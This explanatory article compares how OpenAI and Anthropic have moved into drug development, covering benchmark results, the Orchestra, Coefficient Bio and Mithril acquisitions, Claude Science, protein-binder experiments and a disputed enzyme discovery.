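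GPT-Rosalind did comparatively well on translation tasks, which involve working out what laboratory and animal results imply for human patients. It passed 57.7% of them, against 36.8% for GPT-5.5. It passed 45.1% of tasks with text alone, but only 28.1% of those with attachments or web links and 14.8% of those that required a number as the answer. On 109 tasks, it rarely passed but still earned at least half the points on average. A scientist could use such answers as drafts, but an agent that acted on them automatically would be relying on wrong answers.

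GeneBench-Pro is a harder successor to GeneBench, with 129 problems that would each take an expert an estimated 20 to 40 hours. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) explains that the benchmark's designers simulated the data for every problem, so they know the right answers and can check that plausible mistakes lead to wrong ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, solved 28.7%, or 31.5% in its more expensive Pro mode. At $200 an hour, an expert would cost $4,000 to $8,000 per problem, while the model cost several dollars. Someone still has to find out which of the model's answers are right, which reduces the saving. One reviewer, Lex Flagel of the genomics company Gencove, said most of the agents seemed to fail on flaws in the data, such as samples with swapped ancestry labels, because they "aren't cautious enough".

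In November, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench, a test made up of 100 routine tasks. The tasks use raw experimental data, including the failed experiments and unclear images that papers usually leave out.

In April, the original GPT-Rosalind scored highest among models with published results on BixBench, a test of realistic biological data analysis, though there were fewer results to compare it with. It also beat GPT-5.4 on six of the 11 tasks in LABBench2, which include searching literature and designing laboratory procedures. Its largest improvement was in designing the DNA and enzymes needed to copy a gene.

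### The Dyno test and the best of ten

Also in April, OpenAI tested GPT-Rosalind with Dyno Therapeutics, a company that uses AI to design gene therapies. The model had to predict the function of RNA sequences and generate new ones. Dyno had never published the sequences used in the test, so the model couldn't have learned the answers in training. OpenAI compared the model's results with 57 past scores from human experts.

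Compared with 57 scores from human experts, the best of the model's ten submissions ranked above the 95th percentile on prediction and around the 84th on generation.

Taking the best of ten submissions makes a large difference. If a model were only as good as a typical expert, each submission would be like a random draw from the human scores, with a 16% chance of landing above the 84th percentile. The chance that at least one of ten would do so is 1 − 0.84¹⁰, or about 83%. For the 95th percentile, the chance rises from 5% to about 40%. The best of ten would land above the 93rd percentile about half the time, so the result on generation is no better than an ordinary expert might get with ten tries.

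This calculation assumes that the ten submissions are independent, but a model's submissions probably resemble one another. If so, the extra tries helped less, and a typical submission scored closer to the best one. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the score of a typical submission or the number of tries the experts had, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

Picking the best of ten is also more practical for designing sequences than for making predictions. A laboratory that can afford the tests can make ten new sequences, test them all and keep the best. But if it has ten conflicting predictions, it can't tell which is best until it runs the experiment that the prediction was supposed to replace.

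### Work that lasts for months

In all of these tests, someone has already chosen the question and gathered the material, and the task ends when the model answers. None of them follows a drug program over months, and MedChemBench leaves out clinical development. OpenAI calls LifeSciBench evidence of what models can do on single tasks, and says that finding out whether models speed up discovery would require longer studies of real research.

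Small error rates matter more over a long period. Suppose an agent updates a program's plan once a week and gets each update right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, it has a 59% chance of making no errors in a year (0.99⁵²). People would catch some of the mistakes, but perhaps only after a contractor had booked staff for the wrong week.

OpenAI could test this by replaying the records of a finished drug program. Testers would give the agent the old messages, reports and invoices in date order, then compare when it flagged each delay with when the managers noticed it. They would also need to count false alarms, because managers who get several a day will stop reading the alerts. The records would have to come from a drug company, since few are public.

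### The gap that Orchestra fills

Rosalind's current uses are limited to laboratory research. The product page lists analyzing sequencing data, choosing targets, comparing molecules and planning experiments. According to OpenAI's help page, GPT-Rosalind is most valuable in early discovery and best suited to biologists working at that stage and specialists in biological data. Orchestra built its software for later work in drug development, done mainly by managers and executives.

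The KRAS example shows how GPT-Rosalind and Orchestra's software could work together. Suppose the scientist decides the best follow-up is an animal study of drug resistance. GPT-Rosalind can help design it, but someone must then find out which CRO could run it, whether the budget covers it, and whether the results would arrive before the company chooses patients for its next trial. Orchestra's software would hold much of that information. If the scientist could see it while comparing options, they might find that a slightly less informative study that finished two months earlier was the better choice.

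Information could also flow from GPT-Rosalind to Orchestra's software. When a toxicology report arrives, GPT-Rosalind could judge how serious a finding is, and Orchestra's software could then work out which dates depend on it. The LifeSciBench scores suggest that extracting the numbers from the report would be the hard part. The 5.5 model was fairly good at explaining what results mean for patients but poor at working from files and giving exact numbers, and a toxicology report is a long file full of numbers. However, newer models are probably better, and finding a dose in a table is easier than most LifeSciBench tasks.

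Integrating Orchestra into Rosalind first requires live company data. Rosalind's ready-made connections lead mainly to public databases. OpenAI says on its help page that using a company's internal data is "not fully available out of the box" and may require custom work. For large datasets, a user points GPT-Rosalind to stored files and it runs a focused analysis when asked a question, but Orchestra's agents have to detect changes without being asked. The purchase doesn't by itself connect the separate systems that OpenAI described, so each customer's finance, laboratory and contractor software would still need to be linked.

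Permissions would have to change too. Approved customers may use GPT-Rosalind only for internal work by authorized staff, and OpenAI forbids them from giving outsiders access to it through a product or an agent. A drug program depends on outside contractors, so either the contractors would need their own approval, or OpenAI would have to let them see an agent's output without using the model directly.

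Permissions inside a company are also more complicated than access to a model. In ChatGPT workspaces with custom roles, turning a permission off in one role has no effect if another of the user's roles grants it. That may be acceptable for deciding who can use GPT-Rosalind, but if program data followed the same rule, a chemist added to a budget group for one meeting could keep access to every contract price. An agent adds another risk because it may have access to more than the person it is writing for. If it has read a confidential contract, its summary for a laboratory team could reveal the price without anyone opening the file. The software therefore has to check the reader's permissions as well as the agent's.

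Ordinary code should still do some of the work. Yunyun Wang, OpenAI's product lead for life sciences, told Buntz that models, whose output can vary from run to run, are good at writing workflows that give the same result every time and at checking the output. In a drug program, an agent could read the message about a late batch and have planning software calculate the new dates, so that the same delay always gives the same answer.

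The last requirement is a record of changes. Rosalind's plugins already save the steps and files behind an analysis, so an expert can see how the model got from the data to a result. A program plan also needs a history that shows the old date, the new date, the document that prompted the change, the person or agent that made it, and the person who approved it. Suppose an agent delays a trial by three months because a toxicology report calls for a longer animal study, and the CRO then corrects the report. The company can easily restore the trial date, but it also has to find the batch it postponed, the clinics it released and the budget it moved because of the original report. It can do that only if the software recorded why each of them changed.

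## Anthropic's purchase of Coefficient Bio

Anthropic bought Coefficient Bio, a New York startup applying AI to biology, six months before OpenAI bought Orchestra. Coefficient was much younger than Orchestra. It was about eight months old and had fewer than ten employees and no public product. The reported price was just over $400 million, all in Anthropic stock.

### How the deal became public

The Information's *Anthropic Acquires Startup Coefficient Bio for About $400 Million* broke the news in early April 2026, citing one person with knowledge of the deal. On April 3, journalist Eric Newcomer's *Anthropic Buys Stealth Dimension-Backed Coefficient Bio in $400M+ Stock Deal* (2026) added details from a letter that the venture capital firm Dimension had sent to its investors. Dimension had owned about half of Coefficient, and the figure of just over $400 million comes from its letter.

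Anthropic and Dimension declined to comment to Newcomer. TechInformed's *Anthropic moves deeper into biotech with reported Coefficient Bio deal* reports that sources told TechCrunch the deal had closed but would not discuss the amount. Dimension's letter to its investors is the best of this evidence on price, because misstating a sale to them would risk legal trouble. But Dimension had a reason to present the sale favorably, since it was reportedly raising a $700 million third fund, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic just paid $400 million for a startup*. Anthropic's shares also had no market price in April, so the dollar figure depends on the value Dimension assigned to them.

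The most likely place to find an official price is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its November share sale, but the company may not have had to disclose one. US securities rules generally require a buyer to publish an acquired company's accounts only if the purchase is large relative to the buyer, with thresholds starting at 20% on several measures. Coefficient cost about 0.1% of Anthropic's value. In September, The News International's *Anthropic sets up biology lab to expand AI drug research* (2026), relaying a Reuters report, still gave the price as $400 million.

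### The founders and their research

Press reports name four co-founders. Two came from business roles. Aris Theologis, the chief executive, had been chief business officer at Evozyne, where he set up a partnership with the chip maker Nvidia. Joyce Hong had spent nearly five years as a principal at the drug company Roivant Sciences. The other two, Nathan Frey and Samuel Stanton, are machine-learning researchers.

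Reports differ on Frey's last employer. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Anthropic acquires stealth AI startup Coefficient Bio in $400M deal*, Frey was a principal scientist at Biogen until September 2025. TechInformed notes that Frey's own website lists Prescient Design, Genentech's AI drug-discovery unit. The Information found the same employer on LinkedIn, and The Next Web also names it. Biogen and Genentech are separate companies, so Biogen is almost certainly a mistake.

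At Prescient, Frey led a group that worked on designing molecules with machine learning and on biological foundation models, which learn general patterns from large collections of biological data. Frey has published more than 20 papers and won an Outstanding Paper Award in 2024 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The winning paper, *Protein Discovery with Discrete Walk-Jump Sampling*, is about antibodies, the immune proteins that many modern drugs copy.

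An antibody is a chain of amino acids, and most random changes to the chain produce a protein that doesn't work. The few good sequences are scattered among a huge number of bad ones, which makes it hard for a model to move from one good sequence to another. Frey and colleagues added noise to the sequences, which blurs the gaps between the good ones. Their model moves through the noisy sequences in small steps (the walk), then removes the noise in a single step to get a clean sequence (the jump). In laboratory tests, 70% of the designs that worked bound their target at least as well as known antibodies did.

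Stanton has worked on how to choose which designs to test. A model may propose a million sequences when the laboratory can afford to make 50. In a method called Bayesian optimization, software predicts how well each design will perform, estimates how uncertain that prediction is, and picks the batch with the best prospect of improvement. After the tests, it updates its predictions and picks again.

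A drug company faces a similar choice when it decides which study to pay for next, but it gets results to learn from less often. A laboratory can test hundreds of protein sequences in a few weeks, while a company may run only a handful of trials on one drug in a decade. Methods that work well for choosing proteins may therefore not work for choosing trials, at least without data from many companies.

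The Next Web describes nearly all of the team as former Genentech researchers. That is hard to reconcile with the staff of six that Fierce Healthcare reports from the PitchBook database, because the two exceptions, Theologis and Hong, would make up a third of the team. The description would be more accurate for a staff of nine.

### What the platform was meant to do

The Information reported that Coefficient was developing a platform that would let AI plan drug research and development, manage clinical regulatory strategy and identify new drug opportunities. The Next Web listed almost the same tasks but reported that Coefficient had already built the platform. The Information's wording is probably safer, since the publication had a source close to the deal and Coefficient was so young.

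The two reports also differ on the last task. The Next Web describes it as finding new drug candidates, while the other report refers to opportunities, which is a broader term. An opportunity could also be a disease that nobody treats well, or a drug that another company has dropped and might sell cheaply. Finding these requires knowledge of markets and patents as well as protein design, and would have suited the two founders with business backgrounds.

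Two of the three reported tasks involve planning a drug program, so the purchases don't divide neatly into science for Anthropic and operations for OpenAI, despite the research done by Coefficient's founders. Suppose a company has an antibody that might treat either severe asthma or a rare lung disease. A research and development plan would set out which animal studies and trials to run for each disease, and in what order. A regulatory strategy would cover what evidence FDA is likely to want, and whether the rare disease would allow a smaller trial. The company would then choose which disease to pursue first.

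Orchestra's software was also meant to help with that choice, by comparing paths to market. Its agents would then follow the chosen plan for years, tracking whether the work was getting done. The reports describe Coefficient's platform mainly as a way to help a company decide what to do, and none mentions it tracking the work afterwards.

In January 2026, Stanton wrote in a recruiting post that Coefficient's work would change "how the industry learns and makes decisions". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reportedly acquires medical AI startup Coefficient Bio for $400M+* (2026) treated this as a hint that the company was automating important research tasks. The phrase could equally refer to decisions about which programs to fund, and a recruiting post is weak evidence for either interpretation.

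Anthropic's plans also covered both kinds of work before the purchase. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, who heads its biology and life-sciences group, told Fierce in January that Anthropic's models should have skills ranging from early discovery to commercialization. The Coefficient team joined his group. In August, Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* reported that Claude had designed proteins that bound 14 of 15 targets. Frey and Stanton did similar work at Genentech, but that doesn't show that they took part in this project.

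The contrast between science and operations therefore fits the startups' best-known people better than their software. Frey and Stanton came from protein design, while Orchestra's founders came from a company that sells laboratory software.

### What $400 million bought

Coefficient had fewer than ten employees, so the $400 million purchase came to more than $40 million per employee. The figure would be about $44 million if there were nine employees and $67 million if there were six.

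Anthropic paid $400 million in stock, about 0.1% of the $380 billion at which investors had valued it in February. At the time, its revenue was running at $14 billion a year, or about $400 million every ten days. The purchase would pay for itself if the team added slightly more than 0.1% to Anthropic's value, so the price is weak evidence of what Coefficient would have been worth on its own.

Dimension also reported in its letter an internal rate of return of 38,513% on its investment, which allows a rough estimate of how much it put into the startup. This measure converts a gain into a yearly rate, so a large gain made in a few months produces a very high figure. Money growing at that rate would multiply about 386 times in a year, or about 53 times in eight months (386 to the power of ⅔). If Dimension's half of Coefficient was worth $200 million, the firm had invested about $3.8 million.

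This figure is an inference that depends heavily on when Dimension invested. If most of the money went in six months before the sale, the multiple falls to about 20 and the investment rises to about $10 million. That timing is plausible because Frey was at Genentech until around September and The Information dates the founding to the fall. The Decoder's *Anthropic drops 400 million in shares on an eight-month-old AI pharma startup* calls the 38,513% simply a return. If it were the total gain rather than a yearly rate, Dimension would have invested only about $500,000, which seems too little for half of a company with several senior employees.

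Even $10 million is a small sum for building AI models for biology. It could pay a few specialists for several months and cover some computing, but it probably wouldn't cover training a large model or doing much laboratory work. Unless other investors put in far more, most of the price Anthropic paid was for something other than Coefficient Bio's existing software.

### Buying staff or buying a product

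| | Coefficient Bio | Orchestra Bio |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Date in 2026 | Reported in early April | Announced October 20 |
| Price | Just over $400 million in stock (reported) | Undisclosed |
| Age | About eight months | Four or five years |
| Staff | Six to nine | About 20 in July |
| Product | None public | Software for tracking and planning drug programs |
| Customers | None reported | Pilots and design partners, none named |
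| Destination | Health Care Life Sciences group | Rosalind |

Anthropic very likely would not have wanted Coefficient without its staff, which makes the deal look more like an acqui-hire than a product purchase. Pharmaphorum's *AI giant Anthropic buys Coefficient Bio for $400m* reports that Coefficient's website was only a landing page and concludes that Anthropic seems to be buying talent. The Decoder reaches the same conclusion. Coefficient had no customers, so Anthropic could drop or rewrite whatever the team had built without upsetting anyone.

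However, about half of the price went to Dimension, the investor that had incubated the company. If the founders and employees held all the rest, they shared about $200 million, or $22 million to $33 million each on average. Anthropic could have offered the same people jobs without buying the company or paying Dimension. Buying the company brought the whole team over at once, along with the rights to its work, and avoided a dispute with Dimension, which had just funded it. Anthropic may also have valued unpublished models or data, which outsiders can't assess.

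Coefficient looks mainly like an acqui-hire, while Orchestra looks like a purchase of both the team and the software. OpenAI might have had some use for Orchestra's software without the team, because it had been in development for several years and some companies had at least tried it. OpenAI has many engineers who could write planning software, but they lack experience of how a biotech company tracks a toxicology study or a manufacturing contract. Some of that knowledge is in the code, in the records and links the team chose to include, but most of the reasons for those choices are known only to the staff.

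The fate of the products would be better evidence than the buyers' statements. If Orchestra's customers can move their existing plans into Rosalind, OpenAI has kept the product. If OpenAI closes the old service and releases something new a year later, the purchase will look more like Coefficient's. Anthropic's recent purchases also differed in this respect. SiliconANGLE counts Coefficient as Anthropic's third purchase in six months, after Vercept, a startup that automated computer tasks, and the developer of Bun, a popular tool for building JavaScript applications. Bun already had many users when Anthropic bought it, while Coefficient had none.

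### The one-person drug company

Anthropic has since bought another biotech company, Mithril Medicine, which was developing treatments for two groups of rare inherited muscle diseases rather than selling software. Anthropic acquired it in July 2026 and announced the deal on October 27, according to Lausson's *Anthropic rachète la biotech d'un seul chercheur qui pilotait 11 labos* (2026). Mithril's founder, Cody Tranbarger, was its only full-time employee. He had help from part-time scientific advisers, money from Atlas Venture, and 11 outside laboratories that did the experiments, according to 凤凰网's *只有一个人的制药公司，被Anthropic在IPO前收购了* (2026). Anthropic did not disclose the price.

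Tranbarger used Claude for much of the work that Orchestra's agents were built to do. Claude organized contracts, tracked progress, managed handovers between laboratories, drafted emails, and helped organize data and plan experiments. Tranbarger still set the direction of the research and judged the results. One of the treatments went from an idea to encouraging early results in mice in under 18 months.

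It is hard to say how much of that speed came from Claude. There was no similar company without Claude to compare Mithril with, and a founder who makes every decision alone also avoids the meetings and approvals that slow down larger firms. Mithril had no finance department or clinical team whose plans could conflict with those of the laboratories. Its experience is better evidence that Claude can help one person manage outside contractors than that it can coordinate a large drug maker.

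Both treatments are now among Anthropic's first internal drug programs. Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) describes the muscular dystrophy work as part of the company's own drug discovery. Tranbarger has joined Anthropic to continue that work and start new projects, and the company expects to be ready for human trials no earlier than the end of 2028, according to 龙玥 in *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药*.

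Mithril is further evidence that Anthropic bought more than science. It gave Anthropic a founder who had used Claude daily to run a drug program, and two programs in which to keep trying Claude. OpenAI can learn about coordination from Orchestra's customers, if they stay, while Anthropic can now learn about it from its own contracts, late shipments and failed experiments. That experience could improve Anthropic's tools, but drug companies may hesitate to share their plans with a supplier that is also developing medicines, especially for the same diseases.

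## Anthropic's software for scientists and its own biology research

Tranbarger used Claude to manage Mithril's contracts and schedules, but neither of Anthropic's two products for scientists includes tools for that. Claude for Life Sciences, introduced in October 2025, connects Claude to the databases and files that drug companies already use. Claude Science, introduced on June 30, 2026, is an application in which agents carry out whole analyses. For its own research, Anthropic has used Claude to design proteins, opened a biology laboratory and started drug programs.

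### Claude for Life Sciences

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude for Life Sciences*, describes two kinds of additions to Claude. One kind, connectors, lets it read from other programs. With the Benchling connector, for example, a scientist can ask about past experiments and get an answer that links to the original notebook entries. Other connectors give access to PubMed, an index of biomedical papers, and to 10x Genomics, for single-cell data. Claude could already connect to Outlook, Teams, SharePoint and the data services Databricks and Snowflake.

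The other addition is skills, which are folders of instructions and code for particular jobs. Anthropic's first scientific skill checks the quality of single-cell sequencing data. OpenAI's sequencing plugin began doing the same job eight months later.

Anthropic also intended the product for clinical coordinators and regulatory affairs managers. When linked to Benchling, Claude can draft study documents such as protocols and consent forms. It can also draft and review regulatory submissions. Anthropic was therefore offering some help with drug development a year before OpenAI bought Orchestra.

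### How Claude Science works

Claude Science is an app rather than a new model. It runs on the Claude models that subscribers already have, according to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Science (beta)*. It gets much of its specialized ability from outside software, including Boltz-2 and OpenFold3, which predict protein structures. OpenAI, by contrast, trained its GPT-Rosalind model specifically for biology.

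Users of Claude Science describe a task in plain language to a coordinating agent. Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026) says this agent has more than 60 skills and connectors for fields such as genomics and chemistry. It can start other agents to search databases, such as UniProt for proteins or ClinVar for genetic variants, and combine what they find. Users can add their own specialist agents and save a series of steps as a new skill.

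When an analysis needs more computing power than a laptop has, Claude Science drafts a plan, asks before using a new resource, and sends the job to the laboratory's own computers or to rented ones. Large datasets can stay where they are, because the app sends Claude only the information needed for each step.

A reviewer agent then looks for wrong citations, numbers with no clear origin, and figures that don't match their code. Each figure comes with the code and software environment that produced it, a plain description, and the full message history, so another scientist can rerun the analysis months later. These checks are better at catching execution errors than poor choices of method. If the coordinating agent picks the wrong control group, the conclusion can be wrong even if the citations and code are correct.

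One early user, Manifold Bio, designs medicines that travel to a chosen organ and used Claude Science to pick targets for its latest experiments. The agents assessed whether each protein sits on the surface of the right cells and would be safe to target, then ranked the candidates by criteria Manifold had learned from its own data.

Stephen Francis, who studies brain tumors at the University of California, San Francisco, said the app cut the time some genetic analyses take to roughly a tenth. Francis's group checked the results independently. Jérôme Lecoq, a neuroscientist at the Allen Institute, used the app to produce about ten long literature reviews, each of which could previously have taken the team up to two years. Lecoq's team is still working with experts to improve the agents that check the reviews. Anthropic chose these examples, which concern analysis and writing, so they don't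 show how much sooner a drug program would finish.

### Trials, filings and program coordination

The table compares the functions that Anthropic and Orchestra have described. A function that a company has not described may still be possible, since a general model can attempt almost any text-based task.

| Function | Claude for Life Sciences | Claude Science | Orchestra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search papers and databases | Yes | Yes | Not described |
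| Analyze laboratory data | Yes | Yes | Not described |
| Draft study protocols and consent documents | Yes | Not described | Not described |
| Draft and review regulatory submissions | Yes | Not described | Not described |
| Track studies and flag likely delays | Not described | Not described | Yes |
| Compare spending with the budget | Not described | Not described | Yes |

Anthropic's products help with trials and filings mainly by working on documents. In the failed-batch example, a regulatory manager could ask Claude to draft the IND, and Claude might flag that the release tests on the second batch were missing. Claude would do this only when asked, whereas Orchestra's agents monitor for the change and work out which other dates it affects without a request.

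A drug company could build something similar with Claude. The connectors already reach email and shared files, and the company could write a skill that looks for late studies. The company would still need a shared plan that records the dependencies, a way to keep the agent running for years, and rules about who may change a date. Claude Science doesn't appear to provide these, because Anthropic designed it around research sessions on a laboratory's own computers.

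Anthropic now makes stronger claims about how much Claude can do alone. *Anthropic says Claude can run science experiments now* (Buntz, 2026) contrasts two of the company's events. In January, Kauderer-Abrams advised customers not to let Claude write clinical trials and deal directly with the FDA on its own. In June, Zubair Jandali, who leads sales to health care and life-sciences customers, said Claude could now "run the work". Jandali was referring to the cycle of running an experiment, analyzing the data and choosing the next question. Claude Science can do much of the analysis, but people or outside laboratories still do most of the experiments.

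### Proteins that bind their targets

In August, Anthropic published a test of how well Claude Science handles one part of drug discovery. The company asked two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview, to design minibinders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target protein. Many medicines work by attaching to a protein and blocking it. Finding a new binder has traditionally taken a specialist weeks or months per target.

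Anthropic gave the models a prompt of about 30,000 tokens, internet access, papers on protein design and a large amount of computing power. Staff approved access requests, kept the computers running and ordered the finished designs, but gave no further scientific advice. Claude chose where on each target the proteins should bind, ran publicly available design programs, used other programs to predict which designs would fold and bind, and revised the designs over several rounds. In each setup, it submitted 30 designs per target.

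| Setup | Time | Computing limit (Nvidia H100 hours) | Designs that bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, all targets together | 48 hours | 12,500 | 22.6% |
| Mythos Preview, all targets together | 48 hours | 12,500 | 26.7% |
| Mythos Preview, one target at a time | 24 hours per target | 2,500 per target | 35.1% |

Working on one target at a time gave the best result, but it also allowed more than twice as much computing per target, and Anthropic left two of the targets out of the combined runs. The gain therefore can't be attributed solely to working on one target at a time.

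Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made the proteins and tested them. Adaptyv says it did not know which Claude model had designed which protein. Across all the setups, 354 of 1,320 designs (26.8%) bound to their targets, and Claude succeeded against 14 of 15 targets. Anthropic had chosen a sixteenth target, but the tests on it were inconclusive because the protein clumped.

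The success rate ranged from 0% to 90% depending on the target. None of 90 designs was confirmed to bind maltose-binding protein, which has a smooth surface with little to hold on to. Mythos Preview also failed on TNFα, a protein that triggers inflammation. The generally weaker Opus 4.8 succeeded on it, and Anthropic doesn't know why.

Anthropic compares these results with a typical success rate of 10% to 15%, which it calculated from Proteinbase, a public collection of protein designs. That baseline is rough because the collection covers different targets, and some proteins are much easier to bind than others. A comparison on the same target is more convincing. In the single-target runs, 12 of Mythos Preview's 30 designs (40%) bound to RBX1, a protein that helps cells destroy other proteins. Entrants in an Adaptyv competition had a 3.7% success rate against RBX1, equivalent to about one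 binder from 30 designs. The entrants may have had less computing power, but luck is very unlikely to explain a gap that large.

The tests also measured how tightly the proteins bound, which is usually expressed as the concentration at which half of the target is occupied. A lower number means tighter binding. Claude's best RBX1 binder reached 3.9 nanomolar, compared with 25.7 for the competition's best. For 15-PGDH, an enzyme, the best figure fell from 1,700 nanomolar to 33.4, a 50-fold improvement but still above Anthropic's high-affinity cutoff of 10 nanomolar. Claude met the cutoff for at least six targets.

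Adaptyv says anyone curious about science could now run such a campaign from a laptop in a few weeks, for a couple of thousand dollars. That budget probably buys far less computing power than Claude had here. If an hour on one H100 chip costs $2.50, the computing limit for a single target in Anthropic's test would cost $6,250, before any laboratory work. A cheaper campaign might still find binders but might not match these success rates. Adaptyv sells the laboratory tests, so it benefits if more people run these campaigns.

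A smaller test followed in September. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 designed 12 candidates with a hit rate of 50%. Twelve candidates are too few to show that the newer model is better. The hit rate measures only whether the proteins bind, though Deutscher describes it as a measure of therapeutic potential.

### From a binder to a drug

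A protein can bind its target without changing what the target does. TNFα, for example, causes inflammation by attaching to receptors on cells. A protein that binds the wrong part of TNFα would leave it free to attach, and the patient's inflammation would continue. Researchers have to test the protein on living cells to find out whether it blocks TNFα.

Adaptyv lists further steps after that. The protein must be stable, be possible to manufacture reliably, work in more realistic models of human tissue, and be tolerated by animals and then patients. It could also attach to other proteins, provoke an immune reaction or leave the body too quickly. Several of Opus 4.8's TNFα binders also attached to the monkey and mouse versions of TNFα, so toxicologists could study the same molecule in animals, which isn't possible with a binder that attaches only to the human version.

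Minibinders aren't a standard type of drug either, as Anthropic acknowledges. It says that even for common types such as antibodies, a high-affinity binder is only the first step toward a drug-like molecule.

The time saved also looks smaller relative to a whole program. If Claude shortened the design work by three months, that would be less than 2% of a 15-year program, and it would bring approval forward only if design was on the critical path. Designing a better molecule could matter more than designing one faster, because it might avoid a failure in trials years later, but this experiment provides no evidence about that.

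### The four-day chemistry report

The same August post describes a less prominent experiment that is more relevant to delays. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the raw files from a contract laboratory's routine check of a compound. The files came from two instruments, one that shows how the hydrogen atoms in a molecule are arranged and another that separates a sample into its components to measure its purity. Claude processed the two sets of files in 23 and 19 minutes. It put the purity at 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's 96.33%.

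Claude also proposed a follow-up test with heavy water, which the laboratory had already run. When Claude received those results, it first reported that all four peaks in question had disappeared, then checked its work and found that only two had.

Anthropic compares Claude's time with the four days between the laboratory's first measurement and its report. Most of those four days were spent waiting, so the comparison is misleading if read as four days of analysis. The laboratory ran the heavy-water test three days after the first measurement, and nobody could have finished a report that included it before then. The laboratory recorded only about two minutes of hands-on processing for each hydrogen spectrum.

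Software could reduce some of that waiting by analyzing each file as soon as the instrument produces it. It could also request the follow-up test on the first day, before a chemist would have noticed the need for it. These savings would come as much from better handovers as from faster chemistry. Anthropic similarly says that much of the work of speeding up drug development concerns policy and operations rather than scientific ability, but it has not offered a product like Orchestra's to address this.

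### Anthropic's laboratory

Anthropic had its binders tested elsewhere, but by then it also had a wet lab, for physical experiments, in the San Francisco Bay Area. In a September interview with Reuters, republished in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program* (2026), Kauderer-Abrams confirmed this and compared the arrangement to that of most biotech companies, which do some experiments themselves and pay partners for others. A spokesperson later said the lab was not specifically for drug discovery.

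Five days later, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) introduced the research group behind the laboratory. Anthropic formed the group in spring 2026 to study fundamental biology, and wanted one team to handle everything from training Claude in biology to running experiments.

Accounts differ on who does the physical work. Deutscher, relaying Reuters, reports that Anthropic will use robots controlled by Claude. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026), Anthropic says human scientists do all of it, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Claude may run the equipment one day but doesn't now. Both accounts could be true if the robots are planned but not yet in use. Anthropic already has a protocol, the Model Hardware Standard, that lets Claude operate laboratory instruments, and outside organizations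 have been testing it since August.

### The enzyme system and its critics

In the group's first result, Claude found an unusual arrangement in the DNA of phages, viruses that infect bacteria. A gene for a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, sits beside a partner gene and a row of evenly spaced repeats. Anthropic named the arrangement array-associated reverse transcriptases, or ART. The repeats resemble those in CRISPR, the bacterial defense system that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes.

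*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how scientists asked Claude to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins. For each task, one agent planned and ran the work and another reviewed it. Agents could also open new tasks. After 21.5 hours and 949 agent sessions, the agents had examined 3,564 families of possible partner genes and filed 19 reports for people to read.

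An agent made the discovery during a side investigation, when it noticed the repeats while reading raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme. It counted them, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before reporting the finding.

Anthropic's scientists then showed in the laboratory that the phage transcribes the repeats into a set of short RNAs. They have not shown that the enzyme is active or that it acts on those RNAs, and nobody at the company knows what the system does for the phage. CRISPR became useful because researchers worked out how it finds and cuts DNA. ART shares CRISPR's layout, but nobody has yet shown that it has a comparable function.

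Some scientists thought Anthropic had overstated the finding, according to a September 24 Bloomberg report that Mills cites. According to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), MIT Technology Review called the agents' contribution laboratory grunt work. The magazine also reported on a widely shared post by a biologist, who argued that finding an odd cluster of genes is often the easy part and that working out its function is the real discovery. The chief executive of the drug maker Eli Lilly endorsed the post.

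Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer who read Anthropic's report before publication, was more positive, calling the finding intriguing and worth further study. Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, considers it a major advance because the AI did most of the work on its own. These views are compatible, since Claude's search can be impressive even if the discovery isn't important.

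There is also a dispute over who found it first. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says colleagues there had studied the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year, but had not published. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) notes that they had also shared their research with Claude, and that Mestre wondered whether Anthropic had used it to train later models.

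Anthropic denies this. According to Bot Mutiny, the company replied that Claude was not trained on user transcripts, that its biology team has no access to them, and that it knows of no earlier publication describing ART. Nobody has presented evidence that Claude learned of the system from Mestre's team. Claude could plausibly have discovered it independently, because scientists already knew of the enzyme and anyone searching the DNA beside it could see the repeats. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, said many researchers knew about these systems. That makes copying less likely but also makes the discovery less novel.

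Mestre has stopped using Claude anyway. A drug company with an unpublished target has the same worry and more money at stake, so Anthropic's denial may not reassure its customers.

For drug programs, the method may matter more than the enzyme. The agents divided up a large search, checked one another's work and decided which results a person should look at. This took coordination, but under much easier conditions than Orchestra's software faces. All the data were in one database, the search finished within a day, there were no contractors to delay it, and a mistake wasted only computing time.

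### Drug programs of its own

Anthropic announced its own drug discovery program on June 30, the day it launched Claude Science. Buntz reports that the program would pursue neglected diseases that drug companies would not work on, but he names none. "Neglected" can cover rare diseases, which have few patients, and diseases common in poor countries, where many patients can't pay. Mithril's rare muscle diseases, which Anthropic took on in July, are in the first group.

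Anthropic presented the program partly as a way to gain experience and credibility with the drug companies that buy its software. Kauderer-Abrams did not say what would happen to a promising drug candidate. Buntz concluded at the time that Anthropic was trying to look like a drug developer to its customers but was not really one.

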